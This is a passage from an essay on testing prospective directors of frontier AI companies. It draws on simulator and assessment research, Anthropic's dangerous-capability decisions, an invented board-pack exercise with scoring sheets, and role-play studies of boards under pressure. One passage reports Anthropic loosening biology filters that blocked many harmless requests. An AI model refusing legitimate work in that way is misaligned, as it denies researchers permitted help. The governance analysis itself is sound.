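Serious accidents are too rare to show whether operators with better test results handle them better. Simulator research does suggest that operators can pass the tests and still respond too slowly when an emergency looks different from those in their training. The Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, tested 14 crews of licensed operators on a simulated steam generator leak. Thirteen crews isolated the leak in time when the instruments showed the usual signs, but only seven did when a second fault hid the radiation readings that normally reveal such a leak.

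### Airline pilots

Airlines used simulators long before they paid much attention to how pilots worked together. In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other two crew members knew fuel was running low but never forced the captain to act. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators recommended that captains learn to involve their crews and that other crew members learn to be more assertive.

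This led to crew resource management, a form of teamwork training. Flin (1995), in *Crew resource management for teams in the offshore oil industry*, lists communication, decision making, assertiveness and stress management among the training's main topics. By then, the nuclear, shipping and medical industries had adopted it, and Flin describes its use with offshore emergency command teams.

Under the standard American rules, an airline captain has to pass a simulator check every year and complete a second check or a simulator training course in between. European airlines check their pilots every six months. The pilot has to handle emergencies such as an engine failure on take-off or a landing with one engine out. Some checks cover a complete flight, so examiners can also see how the crew shares the work and makes decisions. The aviation authority approves the examiners, who are pilots themselves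 and often work for the same airline. A pilot who fails cannot carry passengers until they retrain and pass.

Flin and other European researchers developed a system called NOTECHS in the 1990s for rating these non-technical skills. It covers cooperation, leadership, awareness of the situation and decision making. Examiners rate only what they can observe, and they have to explain any failure in words. They can fail a pilot on these skills only if the behaviour endangered the flight or could have done so, which protects pilots who are merely brusque or quiet.

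Airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but aircraft and air traffic control have also improved, so nobody can say how much the checks contributed. Pilots also do worse when an emergency surprises them. In a 2013 study, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well to stalls, wind shear and engine failures presented as in training, but when the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were slower and much more varied.

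### The US Army's assessment of battalion commanders

Battalion commanders each lead about 500 soldiers, and most future generals come from this group. Spain (2020), in *Reinventing the Leader Selection Process*, explains that senior officers used to choose about 450 commanders a year from some 1,900 eligible lieutenant colonels by scoring their files, spending roughly 90 seconds on each. In a survey of 22,000 soldiers in 2009–10, 20% said they were serving under a toxic leader.

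The army tried a new method in the summer of 2019, mainly on officers from its reserve list for command. McConville and McGee (2019), in *Battalion Commanders Are the Seed Corn of the Army*, report that eight of 26 officers failed or withdrew, and that the officer ranked last of 30 on the reserve list came first. The two generals, who led the reform, presented these figures as a sign of the programme's potential value. But a large change in the ranking shows only that the two methods rank officers differently, which would also be true if the new test were worthless.

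In early 2020, 750 lieutenant colonels went through the full four-day programme. They took a fitness test, wrote an essay, sat cognitive and personality tests, saw a psychologist and worked through an outdoor obstacle course in teams. Beforehand, the army had asked each officer's peers and subordinates, among other things, whether the officer should command a battalion. More than 65% replied, compared with fewer than 15% for most army surveys. Only the obstacle course resembled a simulation, so the programme was closer to the assessment centres that armies used in the Second World War than to a pilot's check.

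On the last day each candidate had a 30-minute interview with a panel of five voting members, three of them generals. An experienced sergeant major, a senior psychologist and a moderator also sat on the panel but had no vote. A black curtain hid the panel and the candidate from each other, and panel members withdrew if they realised they knew the candidate. The questions were all about past conduct, and panels were not supposed to ask hypothetical ones. Candidates had to wait 30 seconds before answering, so that people who think aloud had no advantage over those who think first.

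The panel members had practised on six mock candidates and scored against written descriptions. If two members differed widely in a trial vote, the moderator asked both for their reasons, starting with the more junior officer. The final vote was secret. A company could copy most of this cheaply, although the curtain would do little to hide a well-known candidate's identity.

Of the 436 officers chosen, 150 would have missed out under the old file review. Another 25 officers would have been given a command based on their files, but the panels judged them not ready, many because of consistent evidence that they treated people badly. The assessments cost $2.5 million, or about $3,300 per candidate, excluding the cost of people's time. In exit surveys, 96% of candidates considered the programme a better way to choose commanders. Spain, who advised the programme and moderated a panel, wrote before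 any of the new commanders had taken up their posts, so the figures cannot show whether they led better than the people they replaced. It is unclear whether the army ever found out.

Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports that 54% of eligible officers opted out of the battalion programme in 2024, compared with about 40% in earlier years. Most of those who answered an army survey gave personal and family reasons. After assessors found an officer unfit for command, Charles Hamilton, a senior general, tried to get around the system by arranging a second evaluation, which the officer also failed, according to MOAA's *Army Secretary Formally Establishes Service's Command Review Program*. The officer's name still appeared on the list of eligible candidates. The army removed the name after press reports, and Hamilton lost his post.

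The army made the Command Assessment Program permanent on 16 January 2025 (U.S. Army, *Army publishes directive establishing the Command Assessment Program*, 2025). For lieutenant colonels, the assessment counted for 60% of the final score and the officer's file for 40% (Byerly, *The Command Assessment Program Decoded*, 2025). By early September the army had cancelled the programme (Army Times, 2025). Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders* reports that the army went back to choosing commanders from their files and that officials did not explain why. The cancellation followed a change of administration and is weak evidence that the method had failed.

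The Pentagon has since ordered a different test for officers seeking promotion to general or admiral. Task & Purpose reports that a memo of 28 May 2026 established the test, which evaluates "operational analysis, communications, and decision-making skills". *Pentagon To Launch Battlefield-Style Evaluation For General Promotions Under Hegseth* (Scott, 2026) describes it as a battlefield-style assessment due to start this year. The Marine Corps was still planning its own version in October, according to *Marine Corps plans new warfighter test for future generals* (Terrill, 2026). If the services keep the scores and follow the officers' later careers, the test could eventually provide some of the evidence that the army's programme did not.

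### How a directorship differs

| | Platform managers, reactor operators and pilots | Directors of a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Events** | Mostly types that engineers can list in advance | Possibly the first of their kind |
| **Instructions** | Detailed emergency procedures | A safety framework, which leaves directors to judge unclear results |
| **Feedback** | Often within seconds or minutes | After months, or never |
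| **Practice** | Repeated tests throughout a career | Perhaps an occasional tabletop exercise |
| **Authority** | One person can give the order | The board votes |

The difference in feedback is probably the most serious. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop reliable intuition only where events follow regular patterns and they get plenty of practice with prompt feedback. Experienced platform managers seem to have a repertoire of standard responses from years of drills. A director who has ruled on two doubtful models and never learned whether either ruling was right has had little chance to develop one. So although assessors might reward a pilot for a quick, confident answer, they would have no good reason to reward a director for one.

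Simulators for reactors and aircraft also use physics to calculate outcomes. If an operator closes the wrong valve, the simulator can calculate what the reactor would do, and the operator cannot reasonably dispute the result. No comparable calculation exists for what criminals would do with a newly released AI model. The exercise's designers have to invent that part, as in a wargame, so assessors cannot score a director on how a decision turned out in the way they can score a pilot on landing safely.

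The platform manager's test is also largely about taking command, and someone who does well at it might be a poor director. A director has to persuade colleagues who have an equal vote, and may have to keep objecting after losing a vote. In this respect, a director is more like the junior members of the Portland crew, who had the right information but failed to get the captain to act on it.

Battalion commanders resemble directors more than the others do, because much of their work has no set procedure and its effects take a long time to appear. But the army's programme has the least evidence behind it, and its candidates were all officers with 17 to 20 years in the same organisation, whereas prospective directors come from many professions.

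### What a test for directors could borrow

The offshore industry's use of three emergencies with different outcomes would also work well for testing directors. A board candidate could face one case in which the company can safely launch, one in which the right decision depends on what the candidate finds out, and one in which the only defensible decision is to stop. A candidate who was cautious in every case would then do badly on the first.

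Test designers should avoid making those cases too predictable. The Halden crews and Casner's pilots were qualified, but they performed worse when a familiar problem took an unfamiliar form. Candidates who have read about uplift trials will expect one in the test, and some will have rehearsed the right questions. The test should therefore include at least one problem that the company's safety framework does not cover.

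Assessors could also adopt the offshore practice of separating required actions from matters of judgment before the exercise starts. For example, they might require every candidate to ask what the testers could not check, but leave the launch decision to the candidate's judgment. Following the NOTECHS rule, assessors should take marks off a candidate for annoying the other players only if the behaviour kept useful information from the board. Afterwards, they should let the candidate explain each decision, because there may have been a good reason for an odd question.

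The nuclear licensing test shows that examiners can grade individuals within a crew, although its applicants have defined tasks at a control panel. In a boardroom, assessors would have to rely more on the scripted colleagues and private notes described earlier to grade each person. A company could also follow the army's surveys and question, in confidence, several people who have presented bad news to the candidate. They may know better than any assessor how the candidate takes it. A complaint that four of them share deserves attention, though a single hostile reply might reflect a grudge.

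Repeated testing would be harder to introduce. Pilots accept it because everyone in the job has to do it, but testing only the newest member of a board would cause resentment. A company could give all directors a new scenario every three years, perhaps before reappointment. This would also show whether a director had become less independent after years of working with the same chief executive.

The company would still have to decide what a bad result means. Nobody can assess this job precisely enough to justify a fixed pass mark, so the offshore approach, in which an accountable employer weighs the result with everything else, is more sensible. But the Hamilton affair shows how a powerful person can exploit any discretion to help a favourite. Before the first test, the company should decide who may appoint a candidate despite a bad result. That person should not be the chief executive, and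 should give the rest of the board written reasons for any such appointment.

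## Testing how a candidate handles an ambiguous dangerous-capability finding

Designers of a test for directors of AI companies can use real decisions about unclear findings, although they have no equivalent of Three Mile Island. Anthropic has published its reasons for several such decisions, and outsiders have criticised those reasons. Anthropic's executives made the decisions, but a director reviewing one would read much the same evidence.

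### Anthropic's decisions in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, without knowing whether they were necessary. The threshold for requiring them was the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tasks, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and finding out would have taken longer. The company added filters against dangerous answers about biological weapons, guarded the model's files more closely against theft, and launched while its evaluation continued. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model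 of the same generation, under its ordinary safeguards.

Anthropic could act sensibly without knowing whether Opus 4 had the dangerous capability, because it was able to take the precaution and could remove it later. It had also decided to prepare the safeguards after its previous model showed some improvement on weapons-related tasks. A company without filters ready would have had to choose between waiting and launching without them.

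Anthropic faced a harder judgment in June 2026 over Claude Mythos 5. Its threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model can do the work of the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives evidence on both sides. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. But when other teams used the model to plan catastrophic attacks, every plan had critical gaps. The model rarely produced original ideas, and it sometimes carried on with a plan after detecting flaws in it.

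Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It still restricted Fable 5, the public version of the same model, by passing advanced biology questions to an older model.

The verdict depended partly on how Anthropic had worded the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people seeking novel weapons, but Anthropic changed it to cover AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the model might well have crossed the old threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but a director should know about it before accepting that a model is below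 the threshold.

In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. Its experts had rated the model's help with weapons scenarios on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Anthropic reported that two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0, so an average of their ratings would not represent any of their views.

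In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic's verdict but thought the evidence for it was thin. Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts, and it had not disclosed any outside check of its conclusion. The reviewers also estimated that on one automated test, the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may have been too low. When Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but asked what higher number would have crossed it. Without an answer, each new model can pass because it is only slightly stronger than the last.

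Precautions can also block legitimate work. In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It had made the filters broad so that it could launch sooner, and planned to make them more precise afterwards. Precise filters are difficult to build because medical research can look like weapons research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

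### A trial that found no significant help

Test scores and human trials can support different conclusions without either being wrong. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 without their usual safety filters, while the rest had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

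Models were already outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests leave out much of the practical difficulty, and that novices may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups in their study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. So when Mythos 5 scores 0.56 on a virology test on which experts average 0.22, a director still doesn't know how much the model would help a beginner in a laboratory.

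The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests. Because so few people finished, the researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Two in five people in that group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, which a determined attacker probably would. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, and models have improved a great deal since.

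### An invented board pack

The case below, including the company and its figures, is invented. It is Monday, and the candidate sits on the board safety committee of Larkfield, which plans to release a model called Tern on Thursday. The candidate has 90 minutes to read 12 pages and write a decision. Nobody plays an impatient chief executive, so the assessors can see how the candidate reasons without that pressure.

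| Document | Contents |
|---|---|
| Management summary (1 page) | Tern set off one biology alarm, but a laboratory study found that it gave novices no significant help. Management considers Tern below the threshold and recommends general release on Thursday with the present safeguards. |
| Test report (4 pages) | Tern scored above the alarm level on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. From earlier models, Larkfield estimates that the test detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 25% of safe ones. Before the test, its forecasters put the chance that Tern was dangerous at 10%. |
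| Laboratory study (4 pages) | Three of 20 novices finished the tasks with Tern, and three of 20 without it. According to a footnote, they used a version from before the last two months of training. |
| Safety framework (2 pages) | Larkfield must strengthen its safeguards before general release unless it can rule out that a model significantly helps novices make biological weapons. |
| Options and costs (1 page) | Stronger filters would take three more weeks and block some legitimate medical research. Meanwhile, Larkfield could release Tern to vetted customers only, or send all biology questions to its previous model. |

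Management left the footnote out of its summary, though everything in the summary is true. No novice has tried the version that Larkfield is about to release. Real evaluations raise the same issue. Participants in Anthropic's human tests of Mythos 5.1 generally used an earlier version. Anthropic disclosed this and considered the earlier version representative.

The options are also realistic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a public model with strong biology safeguards and a less restricted version for organisations that apply for access.

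The candidate can send up to five questions to named people at Larkfield, and receives a prepared answer to each. Only candidates who ask how hard the testers tried learn that two people spent four days on the test and had little practice at getting a model to do difficult work. Similarly, candidates learn that Tern's science scores rose sharply in the last two months of training only if they ask what that training changed. Five questions is a tight limit by real standards. When METR examined part of an Anthropic risk report for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it obtained a version of the report with five passages that the public one lacks, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

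After an hour, the assessors hand over an email reporting that an outside laboratory has run a second written test and that Tern triggered the alarm on that test too. According to the last line, the laboratory took its questions from the same collection as Larkfield. The candidate has half an hour left to revise the decision.

By the end, the candidate must decide what happens on Thursday and write a page that the company secretary could file with the minutes. The page should state the decision and the main reasons for it, roughly how likely the candidate thinks Tern is to be dangerous, and what effect the email had. It should also say what evidence is still missing, who has to get it and by when, and what result would change the decision. Every candidate gets the same email. In a short discussion afterwards, the assessors ask each candidate what they would have done if the second test had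 been negative.

### How likely it is that Tern is dangerous

The test detects 80% of dangerous models, but the chance that Tern is dangerous after an alarm also depends on how rare dangerous models are and how often the test flags safe ones. A candidate may overlook this and read the alarm as an 80% chance that Tern is dangerous. Doctors make the same mistake. In a 1978 survey at Harvard teaching hospitals, nearly half of 60 doctors and medical students thought a patient with a positive test had a 95% chance of having the disease. The right answer was about 2%, and they had ignored how rare the disease was.

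If the forecasters are right, 100 out of every 1,000 models like Tern are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 80 of the dangerous models (80%) and 225 of the safe ones (25%), so about 26% of the 305 flagged models are dangerous. The flag more than doubles the estimated risk, but Tern is still probably safe.

| Results so far | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that Tern is dangerous |
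|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One positive | 80 | 225 | 26% |
| Two positives | 64 | 56 | 53% |
| One positive, then one negative | 16 | 169 | 9% |

The last two rows assume that the second test has the same error rates as the first and that the two tests' mistakes are independent. The second test then flags 80% of the 80 dangerous models and 25% of the 225 safe ones, so a model it flags has a 53% chance of being dangerous. It doesn't flag the other 16 dangerous models and about 169 safe ones, so a negative result lowers the chance to 9%, roughly what it was before the first test.

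But the two tests in the email are not independent. If a model could have memorised the answers to many of the shared questions in training, a safe model that tested positive the first time for that reason would probably do so again. If 70% of the 225 safe models test positive again, instead of 25%, and 90% of the 80 dangerous ones do, the chance that Tern is dangerous after two positives is only about 31%. If the laboratory had repeated the same test and got the same answers, the chance would have stayed at 26%. Shared flaws also weaken negative results. Two teams that both prompt a model clumsily can miss the same ability, and their two negative results may be worth little more than one.

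The laboratory study should lower the estimate slightly. Suppose it was as sensitive as Hong and colleagues' trial, with a 36% chance of detecting help that mattered and a 95% chance of finding none if there was none. Its null result would then reduce the estimate from 26% to about 19%. But the study had only 40 participants and used an outdated version of Tern, so the estimate should fall by less than that.

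A director can't decide what to do on Thursday from these figures alone. If the only options were to release Tern or hold it back, a 26% chance that it is dangerous would justify holding it back as long as releasing a dangerous model were more than about three times as bad as delaying a safe one. At 9%, it would have to be about 11 times as bad. Most people would put the ratio far higher for a biological weapon, so even a negative second test might not justify dropping the precaution. But this reasoning could justify holding back almost any model forever, so a director also has to ask how much a particular precaution reduces the risk and what users lose because of it. Sending biology questions to the previous model may remove most of the danger while letting everyone else use Tern.

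Assessors should not require candidates to show the arithmetic. A candidate who writes "perhaps one in four, and the second test adds little because it used the same questions" has understood the evidence. The figures in the exercise are much tidier than any a real board would see. Too few models have clearly turned out to be dangerous for any developer to know what share its tests would catch, so a good candidate may well ask where the 80% came from.

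### A scoring sheet

Two assessors independently score the candidate's questions, written page and answers in the discussion. The candidate's score for this exercise is the average of the six marks. The company should not report the marks as six separate qualities, because assessment centres measure separate qualities poorly.

| What assessors look for | 1 (weak) | 3 (middling) | 5 (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
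| Notices the caveat | Repeats that the study found no significant help. | Mentions the older version but relies on the study anyway. | Explains that no novice has used the version for release, and asks what later training changed. |
| Asks how hard the testers tried | Treats the score as the most Tern can do. | Asks for more testing in general. | Asks who tested Tern, for how long and with what skill, and sees that its real ability may be higher. |
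| Checks the safety framework | Ignores it. | Quotes the threshold but accepts that Tern is below it. | Sees that Larkfield must rule the danger out and has not done so. |
| Compares the costs of both errors | Considers only one error. | Names both but does not weigh them. | Weighs both, including the harm to patients or researchers from delays and filters. |
| Prefers reversible steps | Releases Tern to everyone unchanged, or bans it indefinitely. | Delays the launch without a plan for the delay. | Chooses a step that Larkfield can undo, and sets a date to review it. |
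| States what would change the decision | Says nothing would, or asks for "more data". | Names a further test but no result. | Names a test, a deadline, and the results that would loosen or tighten the restrictions. |

Assessors will have to use some discretion over reversibility. A candidate might argue that a general release is reversible because Tern runs on Larkfield's own servers and the company can switch it off. That is a fair point as long as Larkfield isn't publishing the model's files, but switching Tern off would not undo what someone has already learned from it.

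Candidates who have heard about the exercise will go straight to the footnotes. A second pack with an accurate summary, a weakly supported warning and a large, well-run study would show whether these candidates are suspicious of everything.

### Scoring without an agreed answer

Much of what the sheet covers is not a matter of opinion. Assessors can check whether the candidate's reasoning includes the footnote, and a candidate who reads an 80% detection rate as an 80% chance of danger has made a mistake. A candidate who did badly could still object that nobody can mark the exercise because nobody knows what Larkfield should do. The objection has some force, since Anthropic's own experts could not agree on how much help Mythos 5.1 gave. Several decisions about Tern are defensible, but general release with the present safeguards is not, because it would break Larkfield's own rules.

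Designers could avoid the problem of disagreement by scoring only the reasoning, as the sheet mostly does, so that a candidate can get full marks for either a restricted release or a three-week delay. But assessors may then reward fluency, and a well-coached candidate can recite the right questions without caring about the answers. The sheet also reflects its designers' values, such as a preference for reversible steps.

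Another method is to give the pack to a panel of experts and score candidates by how closely they agree with the panel. Medical educators do this in the script concordance test, which gives full marks for the panel's most popular answer and partial marks for less popular ones. If six of 12 experts chose a restricted release, four a delay and two a general release, those answers would earn 1, 0.67 and 0.33. This method allows for honest disagreement among experts, but it marks down candidates who notice something the panel missed, which is a skill boards need.

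Experts can also share a mistaken expectation. Before Hong and colleagues' trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. A panel that had expected the predicted rates might have marked down a candidate who correctly doubted that many novices would succeed.

With one or two cases per person, scoring only the verdict would mostly measure luck, although it looks like the most objective method. The designers decide in advance whether Tern is really dangerous and give the marks to candidates who guessed right. At a 26% chance of danger, a candidate who releases every such model will be right about three times in four, and the fourth release may be catastrophic.

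Assessing a candidate requires looking at both the reasoning and the verdict. Suppose Carla finds the footnote, asks excellent questions, compares both errors and names the result that would change her mind, but then approves a general release with the present safeguards because competitors' models are nearly as capable. She gets 5 on four lines of the sheet, 3 for the framework and 1 for reversibility, an average of 4. David notices almost nothing and delays the launch because it is better to be safe than sorry, and he averages 1.7. Scoring by reasoning alone would favour Carla, even though she has broken the company's safety framework. If the designers had decided that Tern was dangerous, scoring by verdict alone would favour David, who would probably have delayed a harmless model too.

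A sensible compromise is to score the reasoning but limit the marks for an indefensible decision. Before anyone takes the test, a panel would agree on which decisions the evidence in the pack cannot support. For Tern, these would include general release with the present safeguards and probably an indefinite ban. A candidate who chose one could score no more than 2 overall, unless their explanation showed that the panel had overlooked something. Carla would drop to 2, and David would stay at 1.7. If the panel could not agree that a decision was indefensible, the limit would not apply.

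## Testing how a candidate handles pressure to launch

Nobody argues with the candidate in the Larkfield exercise, so someone who handles it well might still approve the launch if an angry chief executive phoned. Researchers have studied how boards decide under commercial pressure since the 1970s, mostly with role-plays. Their results suggest that asking directors how they would behave is a poor way to predict what they will do.

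### The Panalba experiment

The American company Upjohn sold Panalba, an antibiotic that combined two drugs. Medical scientists had long objected that such combinations worked no better than single drugs and had more dangerous side effects, and in 1969 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved to ban Panalba. J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, turned the Upjohn board's decision about how to respond into a role-play. Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977) covers almost 2,000 players in 10 countries, mostly management students, with some executives on training courses.

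Seven players act as Upjohn's directors and have 45 minutes to decide what to do about the drug Panalba. They read that it brings in about $18 million a year, or 12% of the company's American income, and causes an estimated 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year. Competitors sell equally good drugs at about the same price without the serious side effects. An independent panel of scientists has unanimously recommended a ban, and bad publicity is unlikely to hurt Upjohn's other products. The board can recall the drug at once, stop making it but sell the remaining stock, stop promoting it, or keep marketing it until the ban. The most extreme option is to keep marketing it and use legal and political means to prevent the ban.

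Each player also gets a short role description. Three directors start out in favour of the drug, and the other four have no fixed view. The president knows a friendly judge who could block the FDA, and a lobbyist has suggested getting a politician to overrule it. Players are told to act as they would if they held the role, and in the basic version they are not told to maximise profits.

None of the 57 boards that played the basic version recalled the drug. Forty-five of them (79%) chose to fight the ban, as Upjohn had done. Armstrong also described the case and Upjohn's decision to 71 academics, managers and students in a questionnaire. Of these, 97% called the decision socially irresponsible, and only 2% said they would have made it if they had been chair.

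Armstrong then changed how players understood their job. Some boards learned that Upjohn had a long-standing policy of considering customers, employees, suppliers and the local community as well as shareholders. On other boards, representatives of those four groups held four of the seven seats. Both kinds of board also received estimates of what each option would cost the people affected. A recall would cost shareholders $20 million and customers nothing. Fighting the ban would cost shareholders $4 million, but customers would suffer uncompensated deaths and illness valued at $33.8 million.

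| Version | Boards | Fought the ban | Chose a middle option | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated duty | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Stated duty to shareholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Stated duty to all groups, with harm figures | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Seats for other groups, with harm figures | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Across the last two versions, 22% of boards fought the ban. This is a large improvement, although nearly four in five boards in these versions still left the drug on sale in some form. The harm figures did not help on their own. When Armstrong gave them to boards with no stated duty, those boards were slightly more likely to fight the ban, though the difference was not statistically significant. Directors apparently need both to know about the harm and to believe that preventing it is part of their job.

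This is fairly encouraging for a company like Anthropic, whose directors already have a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against other people's. But its directors would be in a similar position to those in the improved versions of the Panalba exercise only if their board papers included estimates of the possible harm from a launch that were as careful as the revenue estimates.

### Intentions, roles and people

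Players were poor judges of how they would act. Before the role-play, Armstrong asked 268 of them how they would behave as managers. About 76% said they would weigh the interests of all the affected groups, and 21% that they would put shareholders first. Afterwards, players on the basic boards rated their own conduct as slightly closer to putting shareholders first. A candidate's sincere promise to resist commercial pressure is therefore weak evidence of how they will act, and this is one more reason to be wary of hypothetical interview questions.

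However, comparing 2% with 79% exaggerates the gap between intentions and conduct. The questionnaire respondents decided alone, without a role, a time limit or colleagues who already liked the drug, and nobody had told them about the friendly judge. Any of these conditions could account for part of the difference between the two figures.

Armstrong also concluded that the pressure of the role, not differences between individuals, explained the results. Swedish boards fought the ban in 72% of cases, American boards in 79% and boards from other countries in 90%. Boards of older managers fought it in 73% of cases and boards of younger managers in 81%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but only 15 boards consisted of older managers, so the true gap between the age groups could have been as large as 30 percentage points.

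People also differ in more than age and nationality. Armstrong analysed what each board decided, not who argued against it. On the 12 basic boards that chose a middle option, somebody may well have persuaded the others not to fight the ban. A role can affect everyone strongly without making them alike. If pressure lowers every candidate's score by two points, the best candidate still ranks first. The basic version of Panalba would be a poor way to find that person, because a test in which no board reaches the right answer cannot separate good directors from very good ones.

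The results call for caution for other reasons too. Armstrong used whichever classes were available and invented the loss figures to make the case extreme. Students who play directors for 45 minutes also risk nothing by being callous. But Upjohn's real directors made the same choice as most of the players. Thirty-three people ran the exercise over five years, and the basic boards that Armstrong ran made much the same decisions as the rest.

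The biggest difference between the Panalba case and an AI launch is that the harm in Panalba is almost certain. Upjohn's directors disputed this. *The Case of the Detrimental Drug* (Armstrong, 1980) quotes a letter in which the company insisted that the FDA had been wrong and pointed out that about 30 countries, including Britain and Canada, still allowed the drug. Directors of an AI company would usually have much more room for honest doubt, which they could use to justify a launch that everyone wants.

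Uncertainty could make people more willing to go ahead even without pressure. In *Key person ethical decision-making and substandard drugs rejection intentions*, Ren, Wang and Sun (2020) gave two scenarios to 204 people in key posts at Chinese drug manufacturers, who were less inclined to reject a substandard drug when the breach of the rules was minor. That may be reasonable, but it means that a test of pressure has to keep the strength of the evidence constant.

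### Directors' letters and student boards

In 1979 the magazine *Directors and Boards* printed the Panalba case under invented names and asked its readers how they would vote. Few replied. In the letters Armstrong reproduces, the chairman of a manufacturing company and a planner at a cancer centre said they would have recalled the drug. One lawyer would have stopped making and promoting it but sold the remaining stock to doctors who asked for it. Another would have kept marketing it until the ban, and considered it responsible to fight the ban. The chief executive of the lawnmower maker Toro refused to choose because he thought a manager would need far more information. These few volunteers cannot represent directors in general, and they answered on paper rather than in a board meeting.

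It is uncertain how many independent researchers have repeated the full Panalba exercise. A later experiment with a similar design included a more forceful person, a real bank president who played the chief executive of a mortgage lender. Wilhelm, in *Financial Decision Making* (2012), had 25 business students form three boards of the company. In the scenario, the chief executive had let its loan quality collapse and misled the public about it. All three boards recognised this before their meetings.

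In the meetings, the bank president blamed the board for demanding growth and warned one group that its members might be sued. One board voted to tighten standards for future loans but left the misleading statements uncorrected. Another voted five to four to correct them. On the third board, a student moved to dismiss the president, who replied, "Nobody has guts enough to second that!" Nobody did, and that board passed no motions.

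Two of the boards had attended a class beforehand, one on ethical decision-making and the other on biases such as obedience to authority. Wilhelm concluded that the classes made little difference, but three meetings are too few to tell. Only the board that had learned about biases voted to correct the statements. The board that passed nothing had studied ethics and also had the highest average score on a written test of moral reasoning, though the groups' scores did not differ significantly. Wilhelm's video recordings would be more useful than the votes for assessing individuals, because they would show who proposed the dismissal and who looked at the table.

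Colleagues can add to the pressure just by how they vote. Wilhelm describes a 2006 experiment by Gonzalez, Modernell and Paris in which a chief executive always voted for the profitable option and two outside directors then voted in turn. If the first outside director sided with the chief executive, the second tended to follow against their own inclination. A board test could recreate this pressure by having the scripted directors vote before the candidate.

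A written code may not be enough to counter such pressure. In three studies reported in *What's wrong with the treadway commission report* (Brief, Dukerich and colleagues, 1996), executives and financial controllers often chose fraudulent reporting in hypothetical cases, and neither their personal values nor a corporate code of conduct made a significant difference. Armstrong and Green (*Effects of corporate social responsibility and irresponsibility policies*, 2012) are more optimistic about codes that require fair treatment of everyone affected, but they also consider management support and figures on the harm important. A safety framework is a kind of code, so a candidate who can recite it has not shown that they would apply it against the chief executive's wishes.

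Making people explain their decisions does not reliably help either. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully if they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to someone whose views they don't know. When they know what the listener wants, they tend to go along with it. People who focus on being accurate seem to resist this better than people who want to get along.

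Having to justify a decision can even make it worse. *The effects of accountability on bias in physician decision making* (2004) describes an experiment with family doctors in Iowa. Doctors who have two attractive drugs to choose from are more likely to prescribe neither and refer the patient to a specialist instead. This tendency was stronger among doctors who had to defend their choice in writing. Assessors should therefore tell board candidates that they will be asked how they reached a decision, without hinting at which decision the assessors would prefer.

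### Carter Racing and the *Challenger* launch

Toro's chief executive may only have been avoiding an awkward question. But asking for more information is the right response in Carter Racing, a business-school case that Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin wrote in 1986. A motor-racing team has to decide whether to enter a televised race that could win it a valuable sponsor. Its engine has failed in seven of its last 24 races. One mechanic suspects cold weather, the chief mechanic disagrees, and race day is unusually cold.

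The team has a chart of the temperatures on the seven days when the engine failed. Some of those days were cool and some were warm, so players see no clear pattern, and most groups decide to race. The chart leaves out the 17 races in which nothing went wrong, and the full record looks very different. Teachers often offer more information to anyone who asks for it, but few players ask.

| Temperature | Races | Engine failures |
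|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F (18°C) | 4 | 4 |
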